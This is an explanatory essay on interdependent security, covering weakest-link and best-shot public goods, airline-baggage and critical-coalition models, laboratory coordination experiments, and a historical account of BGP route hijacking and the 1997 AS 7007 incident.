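# Security in shared networks where one member's lapse harms the rest

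## How one member's lapse reaches the others

In some networks, each member's safety depends on how careful the others are. This is true of banks that send each other payment messages and internet carriers that pass on one another's traffic. More recently, it has become true of companies that release AI models and of people whose AI agents (models that take actions with tools, often over many steps) work alongside strangers' agents. Economists call this interdependent security. A member who pays for protection can still be harmed through members who do not.

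The simplest example of one member's lapse harming the rest is Anarchia, a low-lying island that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. Each landowner there builds a dyke along their own piece of coast. The sea comes over the lowest stretch first and then covers everyone's land. A blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), gives the island four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Carl builds a low dyke, water from his side floods Andy's land, however high Andy has built.

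Protection from the sea on Anarchia is a public good, because everyone in the group benefits whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for the others. Public goods usually suffer from free riding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, members are tempted to free ride when their benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when contributing probably costs them more than it returns, and when their choice has little effect on how much the others give. On Anarchia, however, an owner who tries to free ride on the neighbours' dykes ends up with no protection, and neither do the neighbours, as the economist Michael Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

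So the owners' trouble is mostly one of expectations. Brooks reproduces a two-owner version from a textbook that Hirshleifer wrote with David Hirshleifer. Each owner can contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. If both contribute, each is 1 better off. An owner who contributes alone loses 1. If neither contributes, both stay at 0. Two of these outcomes are stable, in the sense that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. "Both contribute" is one, since dropping out would turn a gain of 1 into 0. "Neither contributes" is another, since starting alone would turn 0 into a loss. (There is a third, in which each owner in effect tosses a coin.)

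With these payoffs, contributing is worthwhile only if the other owner is at least 50% likely to contribute too. With four owners, the other three must all build, so if they decide independently, each must be at least about 79% likely to do so. With a hundred owners, the figure rises to 99.3%. The owners can also choose from more than two heights. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, proved that any common height is an equilibrium, from zero up to the one the least demanding owner would prefer.

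### Minimum, sum and maximum

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, carried this reasoning over to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian's notation also gives a compact way to see what one member's carelessness does to another. Two people choose efforts x₁ and x₂, which cost c₁ and c₂ per unit. The system works with probability P, which rises with a combination of the two efforts, F(x₁, x₂), and a working system is worth v₁ to one person and v₂ to the other. Person 1, deciding alone, cares about

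P × v₁ − c₁x₁

while the two of them together care about

P × (v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

Person 1's sum does not include the term P × v₂. Person 1's effort changes person 2's chance of having a working system, but person 1 neither gains nor loses from that change. This is a security externality, a cost or benefit that one member's security choices create for others but not for that member.

Its size depends on F, the way the efforts combine. Varian illustrates three cases with the defence of a city. If one wall protects the city and its strength depends on all the work that went into it, F is the sum of the efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over at the lowest point, F is the minimum, so everyone gets the lowest level of protection any one member provides. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, F is the maximum, so everyone gets the highest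 level any one member provides. The second and third cases are still known by Hirshleifer's names, the weakest-link rule and the best-shot rule.

The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, uses greenhouse gases as an example of an outcome that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. One country's cuts help but are not enough if others go on polluting. Asteroid defence depends on the maximum effort, since one successful deflection saves everybody.

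The three rules are special cases of a weighted sum. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Weights of 1 on every contribution produce the sum. A weight of 1 on the smallest and 0 on the rest produces the weakest-link rule, and putting the 1 on the largest instead produces the best-shot rule. Weights that shrink gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest describe a group in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Many real networks are probably like this, which is a reason to treat the pure rules as approximations.

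### Getting in and getting through

Brooks found a more basic gap in the island story, which is that an owner can build a dyke round all of their land, including the side that faces the neighbour. Suppose a square island has one owner on the west half and another on the east. Each has two side-lengths of coast (one full side and two half sides). If the western owner also builds an inner wall, which adds one side-length, they stay dry even if the eastern owner builds nothing. The eastern owner can then shelter behind that wall without helping to build it, and needs to guard only their own two side-lengths of coast. The island ends up with five side-lengths of dyke, where four would have been enough if the owners had agreed to guard the coast together.

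Allemeyer describes low "sleeping" dykes that run in a honeycomb pattern behind the main sea dyke on Germany's North Sea coast. They were the outer dykes until people enclosed new land in front of them. Water that breaks through the outer dyke must also get over the sleeping dykes before it can spread inland.

The phrase "weakest link" blurs the difference between how harm enters a network and how far it spreads once inside. Harm may enter through any of many members, called entry points, so the least careful of them sets the level of protection at the edge, and the minimum rule applies. If the harm must then get past several checks, which are members or controls on the path to a victim, one good check is enough to stop it, and the maximum rule applies.

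Probabilities make the difference plain. Suppose a network has n entry points, and that in a given year each suffers a breach with probability p, independently of the rest. All of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose next that k checks stand between the entry points and the victim, and that each catches a fraction d of the harm that reaches it. If they work independently, harm slips past all of them with probability (1 − d)^k. The chance that harm reaches the victim is the product:

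[1 − (1 − p)^n] × (1 − d)^k

If a network has 100 entry points and each has a 1% chance of being breached, every member looks safe, yet the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If two independent checks on the path each catch a breach 80% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance of harm falls to about 2.5%.

In this example, adding a check reduces harm more than halving every member's risk. If all 100 members halve their risk to 0.5%, the chance of a breach is still 39%, and the chance of harm drops from 2.5% to 1.6%. A third check that is 80% effective would instead cut the chance of harm from 2.5% to 0.5%. One careless member can also offset much of the others' care. If 99 members reduce their risk to 0.1% and the last one stays at 30%, the chance of a breach somewhere is 37%, compared with 9% for the 99 careful members alone. However careful those 99 are,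 the chance of a breach can't fall below 30%.

The 2.5% is an optimistic bound, for several reasons. Multiplying the two terms treats all of a year's breaches as one event, which the checks either stop or miss. That is reasonable if one attacker uses one method everywhere. If the breaches are unrelated and each gets its own chance to slip through, the risk is higher, and the gap widens quickly with the size of the network:

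| Entry points (p = 1%) | At least one breach | Harm past two checks, breaches treated as one event | Harm past two checks, each breach separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4.0% | 33% |

The assumption of independent checks matters even more, because real checks often fail together. Two scanners with the same list of known viruses will both miss a new one, and two clerks with the same training will trust the same forged letter. In the extreme case, the second check misses everything the first one misses and adds nothing. The chance of harm with 100 entry points is then 12.7%, five times the figure the formula gives.

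People who check the same work can also make each other less careful. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows in a theoretical model that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because each checker leaves the work to the others. One inspector who catches 80% of errors misses 20%. If a second inspector joins and both relax until each catches only half, together they miss 25%.

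Attackers choose where to strike and the sea does not, so in this respect a bank is harder to protect than a dyke. Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023), in *Attack and interception in networks*, study a game in which an attacker chooses both a target and a path to it, while every node in the network chooses how much protection to buy. Against such an attacker, k is the number of checks on the route the attacker prefers, and strong checks on other routes don't help.

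### Who lets harm in, who stops it, who pays, who can exclude

Networks of this kind differ in who can let harm in, who can stop it before it reaches others, who bears the loss, and who can exclude a careless member. People on the North Sea coast have been dealing with these questions for at least eight centuries.

On Anarchia every owner has a piece of coast, so every owner can let the sea in. An owner with land only in the middle of the island would have no dyke to build and could not let the sea in, but would flood with the others. Medieval lawmakers in Frisia, a coastal region now in the Netherlands and Germany, seem to have noticed this. Johnston (1995), in *‘Ene zie borch tho bouwenn...’*, dates one law that claimed to bind all Frisians to about the first half of the thirteenth century, and cites an interpretation that it required inland owners, as well as those on the shore, to maintain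 the dyke.

Whoever owns land where an inner wall could stand decides whether to build one to stop the water on its way. The owner has some reason to build it, but less than would be best for the group, because the wall also protects the neighbour behind it, who pays nothing. The owner's calculation leaves out the neighbour's benefit, the same term that is missing from Varian's sum.

On Anarchia, a flood harms everybody, including the owner whose dyke was low, so careless owners have at least some reason to worry. This is special to the island. *Flooding and the weak link game* also describes a valley in which each owner has to clear debris from a shared stream. A blockage floods the land upstream and spares the land below, so an owner at the bottom who neglects the stream can flood everyone above, while an owner at the top can flood nobody else. The less a member suffers from their own lapse,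 the less reason they have to be careful, and the more the others depend on some kind of rule.

The strongest rule is to expel the careless member. Johnston describes a Frisian procedure called "spade-pitching", in which an owner who could no longer maintain a stretch of dyke gave up both it and the land beside it. The Saxon Mirror, a medieval German law book, was harsher. In the Middle Dutch version that the digital library DBNL publishes as *Van de dorpen de dyke ende dam bewaren sollen weder de vloet*, each village had to maintain its own part of the dyke, and anyone living behind it who ignored the alarm when the dyke broke forfeited their land there.

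Excluding a dyke owner is awkward, though, because the stretch of coast remains and someone else has to take it on. Ships are easier to exclude. Brooks notes that when a ship in an Atlantic convoy of the Second World War had engine trouble, the others sailed on without it, and the convoy kept its speed. A careless member is much easier to drop if the entry point leaves with them than if it stays behind.

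Where expelling a member would leave a gap in the shared defence, the group can do the work together instead of leaving it to each member. The 2004 text of the dyke law in Lower Saxony, Germany, takes this approach. All owners of land that the dykes protect must maintain them jointly, and dyke associations look after the main dykes on the mainland. The authorities check at least every twenty years, and more often where a stretch is in danger, that the dykes still have the dimensions the law prescribes.

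## 1983 to 2016: economists model shared protection and test it in the laboratory

How much dyke owners need a law depends on what they would build without one, and Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about this in 1983. In Varian's summary, the gap between what members provide and what would be best for the group grows with the group's size when protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, but size makes little difference when protection depends on the lowest effort. Hirshleifer thought this might be why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when one person's failure can harm everybody.

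Later work showed how much this answer depends on the members being alike, and on their trusting one another to do their part.

### Members who value safety differently

Under the weakest-link rule, Varian's model gives member i a payoff of

v_i × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c_i × x_i

with the same symbols as before. Varian leaves P, the probability that the system works, general. To put numbers in, suppose that P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which means that each unit of effort removes 63% of whatever risk of failure is left. A hospital and a pharmacy share a records system. Effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and a working system is worth 20 to the hospital and 4 to the pharmacy.

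If the hospital ran the system alone, it would increase its effort x until another unit was worth no more than its cost of 1. Extra effort is worth 20 × e^(−x) per unit to the hospital, so it would stop where e^(−x) = 1/20, at 95% reliability. The pharmacy alone would stop where e^(−x) = 1/4, at 75% reliability. When they share the system, its reliability depends only on the lower of their two efforts. The hospital gains nothing by exceeding the pharmacy's effort, so the best they can reach without an agreement is 75%.

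If they chose the level together, each further unit of protection would cost the pair 2, since both must pay for it, and a working system would be worth 24 to them. They would stop where 24 × e^(−x) = 2, at a reliability of about 92%.

Moving from 75% to 92% raises the hospital's net gain by 2.23 and lowers the pharmacy's by 0.43. The hospital could therefore pay the pharmacy any amount between 0.43 and 2.23 to make the move and leave both better off. For example, the hospital could refund two-thirds of what the pharmacy spends. Each unit of shared protection would then cost the pharmacy 1/3 and the hospital 1⅔, and at those prices each would separately choose the joint optimum.

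| | Reliability | Hospital's net gain | Pharmacy's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary outcome | 75% | 13.61 | 1.61 | 15.23 |
| Joint optimum, no payment | 92% | 15.85 | 1.18 | 17.03 |
| Joint optimum, hospital refunds two-thirds | 92% | 14.19 | 2.84 | 17.03 |

The refund works only if the hospital can check what the pharmacy spends on security, and it is easier to check that the pharmacy bought a new lock than that its staff read their email carefully.

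If the two were identical, they would need no payment. Each member alone weighs v against c, and the pair weighs 2v against 2c, so the answer is the same. A member ignores both what extra protection is worth to the others and what it would cost them to match it, and Varian shows that these omissions cancel for any number of identical members. Identical members can therefore reach the optimum unaided, but every lower common level is stable too, as on Anarchia. Varian finds it natural to expect the highest of these levels, since everyone prefers it. He shows that it is the only outcome if members move one after another and can see what earlier members did, because the first then knows that the next will match a high effort.

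Inequality does more damage as a group grows. If a working system is worth the same to everyone but costs differ, the highest cost in the group determines the best voluntary outcome, while the joint optimum depends on the average cost. Adding members leaves the average about the same but makes a very high cost more likely. Suppose a working system is worth 20 to each member, and effort costs 1 per unit for nine members in ten and 10 for the rest, who perhaps run old machines that are hard to patch. A member with a cost of 10 stops at 50% reliability and holds everyone else to that level. The chance of including such a member is 19% for a pair, 65% for a group of ten, and over 99% for a group of fifty, while the joint optimum stays at about 90%.

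### What a court could do

Varian then compares two legal rules that might close the gap. Under strict liability, a member pays the other's losses whenever the system fails, however careful that member was. Under a negligence rule, a member pays only if they fell short of the court's standard of care.

Strict liability works well when protection is the sum of everyone's efforts, because the court can make the member who can prevent failure most cheaply liable for all the losses, and the others' efforts aren't needed. It fails under the weakest-link rule. If the hospital must make good all of the pharmacy's losses, the pharmacy is as well off when the system fails as when it works, so it stops spending on security. The lowest effort is then zero, and nothing the hospital does can protect the system. If the pharmacy is liable to the hospital instead, the hospital stops spending.

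Under a negligence rule, both members stay exposed. Suppose the court sets the standard of care at the joint optimum and the hospital meets it. A pharmacy that also meets it has a net gain of 1.18. If the pharmacy falls just short, it faces a one-in-twelve chance of owing the hospital 20, an expected bill of 1.67 that grows the further short it falls. The pharmacy therefore complies, and a similar calculation applies to the hospital. Varian concludes that under the weakest-link rule the law must use negligence to get the best level of effort.

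However, the pharmacy ends up worse off than with no law at all (1.18 against 1.61), whereas the refund left it better off. The court would also need to know both members' values and costs to set the standard correctly, and to find out after a failure how careful each had been. Varian adds that other stable outcomes remain even with the standard in force. The standard is useful partly because members can use it to predict which outcome to expect of one another.

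### When others' lapses make one's own care pointless

In Varian's model, members share a single system that works or fails for everyone at once. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) instead gives each member something of its own to lose. Its main example is airline baggage, which Heal and Kunreuther (2004) take up again in a more general paper with the same main title. That paper describes the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. By its account, terrorists in Malta checked in the bag carrying the bomb, and it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at each assumed it had been inspected where it started.

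An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb from another airline that does not. In the model, p is the chance that an unprotected member suffers a loss L through its own lapse, and r is the chance that an unprotected member passes harm on to a given other member. Protection costs c and stops only the harm that would enter through the member who buys it. Each member can suffer the loss only once, because a plane can be destroyed only once.

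Take a member with m unprotected others. If it protects itself, its expected cost is

c + L × [1 − (1 − r)^m]

because it still loses L unless all m others fail to pass anything on. If it doesn't protect itself, its expected cost is

L × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^m]

since it must now escape its own lapse as well. Protection is worth buying when the first sum is smaller than the second, and subtracting one from the other gives

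c < p × L × (1 − r)^m

If every other member is protected, protection is worth pL, the full loss it prevents. Each unprotected neighbour cuts that value by a fraction r, because a neighbour's lapse sometimes harms a member whose own protection would otherwise have saved it.

Suppose there are ten members, with p = 0.1, L = 1,000, r = 0.05 and c = 80. What protection is worth to the next member depends on how many have already bought it:

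| Members already protected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of protection to the next member | 63 | 66 | 70 | 73.5 | 77 | 81 | 100 |

If nobody protects, a member who started would pay 80 to reduce their expected loss by 63, so nobody starts, and each member has an expected loss of about 433. If everybody protects, a member who stopped would save 80 but add 100 to their expected loss, so everybody continues, at a cost of 80 each. Both situations are stable, but the first costs each member more than five times as much as the second.

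Once five members protect themselves, each of the remaining five faces only four unprotected others. Protection is then worth 81 to each of them, so they follow. Heal and Kunreuther call a group like the first five a critical coalition, meaning one whose adoption of protection makes it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. The cost of protection exceeds the benefit of going first by 17. Paying five members that difference would take 85 in all and would cut the group's total expected cost from about 4,330 to 800. The first adopter's protection is worth 63 to that member and about 30 to each of the nine others. More than four-fifths of the benefit therefore goes to others as a security externality, which is why nobody goes first without being paid or told to.

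How much this matters in a large network depends on the kind of harm. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) compares a bomb with a computer virus. A bomb explodes only once, so the more partners a careless airline has, the less likely it is to harm any particular one. A virus copies itself, so adding machines to the network doesn't make it less dangerous to each. If r stays at 0.05 while the example grows to a hundred members, protection is worth only 0.62 to the first adopter, and 95 members must protect before the last five want to. If r shrinks as the group grows, so that each careless member spreads the same total risk over more partners, protection is still worth about 64 to the first adopter. A critical coalition therefore looks like a much better policy for airline baggage than for computer viruses.

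Members also differ in how much harm they pass on. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) describe three airlines, the third of which is much likelier than the others to pass on a bomb. While the third airline is unprotected, protection is worth 63 to each of the other two but costs 85, so neither buys it. If the third airline protects itself, the value rises to 90 and the other two follow. Each one's expected costs then fall from 433 to 85. The third airline's fall from 352 to 200, but it would not have moved first, and the other two could profitably pay it to do so. If protection costs the second airline 95 instead of 85, the change spreads in steps, which economists call a cascade. The first airline follows the third, and only then does the second find protection worthwhile.

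Heal and Kunreuther show that, under their assumptions, the smallest critical coalition consists of the members whose lapses do the most harm to others. They also state that the smallest coalition is the cheapest to persuade, but their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. If the most dangerous member is very expensive to persuade, it may cost less to persuade two others instead.

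Tipping is possible only under two conditions. The first is that protection is partial. If it were complete, so that a protected member could neither catch harm from others nor pass it on, each new adopter would make protection less valuable to the rest. A vaccine that always works gives complete protection, as did El Al's practice of checking the bags it received from other airlines. In the ten-member example, complete protection would be worth 433 to the first adopter and 100 to the last. At a cost of 200, seven members would protect themselves and the other three would rely on them. Persuading an eighth would only make one of the seven want to stop.

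The other condition is that a member can suffer the loss only once. If it could suffer the same loss repeatedly, its own lapses would cost it pL whatever its neighbours did, and protection at 80 would be worth buying. Real cases fall somewhere in between. A bank that has already lost everything through a partner gains nothing from its own firewall, but an ordinary data breach leaves plenty that could still be stolen.

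In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), Grossklags, Christin and Chuang modelled a weakest-link network whose members can also choose what they call self-insurance, such as keeping good backups. It reduces a member's own loss from an attack, however careless the others are, but doesn't help anyone else. Suppose an unprotected member's expected loss is 100, full protection costs 40 and full backups cost 60. Members do best with full protection if everyone chooses it. But if the least careful member provides less than two-thirds of full protection, everyone does better with backups, and the shared defence disappears.

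Very little doubt is enough to cause this in a large group. If each member thinks every other member has a 1% chance of dropping out, protection is just worth buying in a group of 23 but not in a group of 24.

### The number game

Varian expected identical members to settle on the best common level of effort. In 1990 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment that strongly contradicted this, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played a game in which each privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. The players could not talk to one another, and after each round the experimenters usually announced only the lowest number.

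If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 could gain or lose a player 60 cents. As with the dykes, a player in a group of 16 therefore had to be about 95% sure that each of the other fifteen would choose 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that players began with widely scattered numbers and then moved quickly towards 1, which 72% of them had reached within ten rounds. The experimenters next made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never lose money. This time 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell again, and 84% of players were at 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the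 game but lacked confidence in fifteen other people, even after a recent run of success at 7.

Pairs did far better. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When players met a new partner each round, their choices drifted with no clear trend, so part of the pairs' success came from getting to know one person's habits. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a paper of 2006, collected the results of this and several similar experiments by group size. They show how quickly success disappears:

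| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 in round five | Lowest number was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Crawford compares this with another experiment by the same three economists, in which pay depended on the group's median number. Those groups, usually of nine people, mostly settled on the median they had started with. One nervous player can set a group's minimum but has little effect on its median.

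### Growing slowly, and choosing partners

Weber ran his own experiment to explain why large firms and communities that depend on everyone's effort exist, even though large groups always failed in the laboratory. He proposed that these firms and communities rarely start large.

The experiment used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. Five control groups of twelve students each played together from the start, and in all five the lowest number fell to 1. In nine other sessions, two people played first while ten watched, and the ten then joined, almost always one at a time. Everybody knew the schedule in advance, and the newcomers had seen the lowest number in every earlier round.

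In three of the nine sessions, the group kept its minimum at 7 as it grew to twelve players, a minimum no control group reached in any round. Two more held minimums of 5 and 3. The other four ended up at 1, though their minimums stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members. The evidence that growing slowly helps is only suggestive because there were few sessions. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the comparison with the control groups gave a one-tailed p-value of about 0.1.

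Newcomers' knowledge of the earlier results seems to have mattered more than the pace of growth. In three further sessions, the waiting players sat in another room and did not learn those results. All three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members, and at least six of the ten newcomers in each chose a number below 7 on their first turn.

Groups could also learn bad habits. In one session, members came to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever somebody joined, so they chose lower numbers and made it fall. In a companion experiment, Weber let a participant act as manager and decide how fast to add people. All four managers added people too fast, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber is clear that these results don't show how a group that is already large and careless can recover, which is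 the more pressing problem for most shared networks.

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that letting players choose whom to play with helps groups coordinate, even with no earlier preparation. Each round, every player picked a number from 1 to 7 and marked which others they wanted to play with. Two players interacted only if each had marked the other. A player's pay depended on the lowest number among their own partners and was reduced in proportion to how many group members they did not interact with, so excluding people was costly. The payoffs were otherwise those of the 1990 experiment, and each group played thirty rounds.

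The working-paper version, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), has the detailed figures. The averages below cover all thirty rounds:

| | Groups | Average number chosen | Average lowest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, everyone must interact | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 players, free choice of partners | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 players, everyone must interact | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 players, free choice of partners | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 |

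Three groups of 24 per condition is a small sample, but all three free-choice groups did far better than any other group.

Players got there by excluding those who chose low numbers. A player who chose at least as high a number as a partner had a 0.6% chance of being dropped by that partner in the next round. The chance was 38.5% for a player whose number was lower than the partner's and the lowest among all of that partner's contacts. More than 70% of the players excluded by someone with a higher number then raised their own, and nearly all kept asking to be let back in. About half the time, dropping someone cost the player who did it money in that round. Exclusion then almost disappeared because it was no longer needed. From the eleventh round on, more than 97% of all possible links in the large groups were active. The main exception was one player who kept returning to low numbers and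 whom some of the others eventually dropped for good.

Riedl and colleagues had worked out beforehand that, under a standard theory of learning, everyone would interact and choose 1 in both versions of the game. The theory was roughly right about the fixed groups and wrong about players who could choose their partners. In the published article, they report that free choice of partners raised total earnings by about 50%. The effect persisted when they changed what players could see and how the payoffs worked, and it appeared even when players lost nothing by being excluded.

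The game left out a risk found in most networks, because a player's earnings depended only on their direct partners. Suppose A deals with G, and G also deals with B, whom A has shut out. In the experiment, B's low number could not hurt A, but in a computer network a virus could spread from B to G and on to A. Riedl and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote about countries that restrict travel during an epidemic. They note that an indirect route is unlikely if the careful countries deal only with each other. That condition is much harder to meet than dropping one bad partner.

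Players could also look up everybody's past choices of effort, and the lowest choice had its full effect on pay in the same round. But a company that neglects its security may suffer no breach for years, and its partners may not know that they have a reason to drop it.

### An attacker who looks for the weakest member

The ten-member example keeps p and r fixed, as if lapses struck at random, but an attacker can look for unprotected members. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) account for this by assuming that the risk to an unprotected airline rises as more of the others protect themselves. They conclude that tipping becomes easier, because staying careless gets more dangerous as fewer careless members remain.

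That is true, but an attacker of this kind also changes how much careful members gain from spending on protection. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year, always breaks into an unprotected member, and from there reaches any given other member half the time. If the other nine members are all unprotected, a protected member has a 50% chance of being harmed. If only one of the nine is unprotected, the chance is still 50%, because the attacker targets that one. With the fixed risks of the earlier example, the same change cuts a protected member's risk from 37% to 5%.

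Members still have reasons to adopt protection. With a loss of 1,000 each, protection is worth 50 to the first adopter, less than the 63 of the earlier example, because the attacker will now enter through a neighbour. Its value then rises faster and passes the cost of 80 once four members have adopted. The last unprotected member would be certain to suffer the attack, and would pay 80 to avoid it. But a member that would lose only 70 has no reason to pay 80, and its lack of protection alone keeps everyone else's risk at 50%.

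Grossklags and colleagues study the case where the harm does not spread. In their "weakest target" game, the attacker breaks into only the least protected member, as a spammer might who needs a few machines and doesn't care whose they are. If the attack always succeeds against the weakest member, no fixed set of choices is stable, because anyone at the bottom can escape by doing slightly more than the next member, and anyone well above the bottom can save money by doing less. If full protection can defeat the attack and costs no more than self-insurance, full protection by everyone can be stable, because a member who slips even slightly becomes the only target. An attacker who targets the weakest may therefore push members to be more careful when each suffers for its own lapse, but that incentive is weakest when the harm passes to someone else.

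Varian adds a short sketch in which attackers also choose how hard to try. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it that way. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. Varian describes one defender and one attacker, but in a network the attacker can choose which defender to face. It will do best against a member for whom security is expensive and who loses little from a breach, however much the other members have spent.

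## 1989 to 2013: internet routing runs on trust, and plans to secure it stall

An airline that screens its passengers' bags at least removes the risk it would otherwise create for itself. An internet carrier that checks routes often gains less, because the checks that would keep its own traffic from being misrouted are usually made in other carriers' routers.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), each a numbered network run by one operator, such as a phone company, a university or Google. ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Yakov Rekhter recalls in the foreword to O'Reilly's *Practical BGP* that he, Len Bosack and Kirk Lougheed sketched the protocol on three napkins over lunch in January 1989. Less than a month later they had two versions that worked with each other. The protocol had no way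 to check whether an announcement was true.

### How an announcement travels

The older and still common kind of internet address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. Addresses are grouped into blocks that share their first bits, and the number after a slash shows how many bits they share. The block 208.65.152.0/22 fixes 22 bits and leaves ten free, so it holds 1,024 addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. It contains the smaller block 208.65.153.0/24, which holds 256.

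In *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?*, the computer scientist Sharon Goldberg (2014) traces how a route to one of Verizon Wireless's address blocks spreads. Verizon Wireless's AS 22394 announces the block to its neighbour, AS 6167. AS 6167 adds its own number to the front and announces the path "6167, 22394" to Level 3, a large carrier with the number 3356. Level 3 does the same and offers AT&T the path "3356, 6167, 22394". Traffic for the block then flows in the opposite direction to the announcements, from AT&T towards Verizon Wireless.

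A network that receives several routes to the same block picks one. In the standard model of this choice, operators consider money first. They prefer routes through customers, who pay them, then routes through peers, with whom they exchange traffic for free, and then routes through providers, whom they have to pay. If routes tie on this, operators take the one that crosses the fewest networks. Local details, such as which exit is nearer, settle any remaining ties.

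Money also determines which addresses a network announces. It announces its own addresses and its customers' addresses to every neighbour, but it announces all other addresses only to its customers, because it earns nothing by carrying traffic between two neighbours who don't pay it.

Together these habits help a false announcement spread. If a customer announces addresses it has no right to (a route hijack), its provider tends to prefer that route because it leads to a customer, and then offers it to all its neighbours.

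A hijacker can capture even more traffic by announcing a smaller block of addresses than the owner does. Routers compare cost and path length only between routes to the same block. If two blocks overlap, a router sends packets for the shared addresses along the route to the smaller block, however long or expensive the path. A hijacker who announces exactly the owner's block gets only some of its traffic, mostly from networks closer to the hijacker than to the owner. Announcing a smaller block inside it can capture all traffic to those addresses from every network that hears the announcement.

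### AS 7007, April 1997

MAI Network Services, an American internet provider, ran AS 7007 and bought its connection from Sprint. Vincent Bono (1997), its director of network services, gave a minute-by-minute account in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, posted to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). At 11:30 on the morning of Friday 25 April, one of MAI's customers sent MAI's router a list of 23,000 routes, covering a large part of the internet. MAI had not properly filtered the routes this customer could announce.

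For reasons Bono could not explain, the router then split the blocks into smaller ones and erased the paths, so AS 7007 appeared to be the origin of all of them. The list grew to more than 73,000 routes, which the router announced to Sprint. Routers elsewhere preferred these routes because they covered smaller blocks than the ones the owners announced. For example, router output in a message from John B. (1997) shows a path to 156.5.0.0, a Unilever block, that ran from AS 7007 through two of Sprint's ASes, 1790 and 1239, to the carrier UUNET.

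MAI's staff noticed within fifteen minutes. At 11:45 they closed the connection with Sprint and phoned Sprint about it, but other providers kept ringing to complain. They restarted the router at 12:00 and unplugged everything at 12:15. Ten minutes later Sprint's operations centre called to say it was about to cut MAI's line because it could still see the routes, even though the router that had announced them no longer had any power.

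Sprint's engineers told MAI at 2:14 that afternoon that the routes "just keep appearing again" when they tried to clear them. The cause was a bug in Cisco routers that also affected networks outside Sprint, as Andrew Partan reported three days later in NANOG's *MAI.net filters* (1997). According to Network World's *An Internet logic brownout* (1997), the trouble ended within about an hour in most places but lasted up to seven and a half hours in a few. A report in the RISKS Digest (1997), a newsletter on computer failures, put the longest loss of contact with the main American carriers at three hours.

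Victims could do little about it. In NANOG's *7007* (1997), Avi Freedman of the provider Net Access described how his staff kept resetting connections to filter out the false routes, which kept coming back through Sprint, UUNET and MCI. Another operator blocked every route that ended in 7007 and promised to continue until MAI explained itself and apologised. This stopped his own network from sending traffic to MAI, but other networks could still send MAI the traffic meant for him. The one useful defence was to announce address blocks as small as the false ones. In *Wow, AS7007!* (1997), Dave Van Allen said he had spent four hours doing this by the end of the day.

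Two filters could have prevented all this, one at MAI limiting what its customer announced and one at Sprint limiting what MAI announced. Steve Corbato (1997), a network engineer at the University of Washington, asked that day why MAI's provider had not filtered its announcements. Sprint had a filter in place by Sunday evening, and Jason Swain (1997), in *MAI.net filters*, told the list that Sprint would now accept only their own routes from MAI and MAI's customers.

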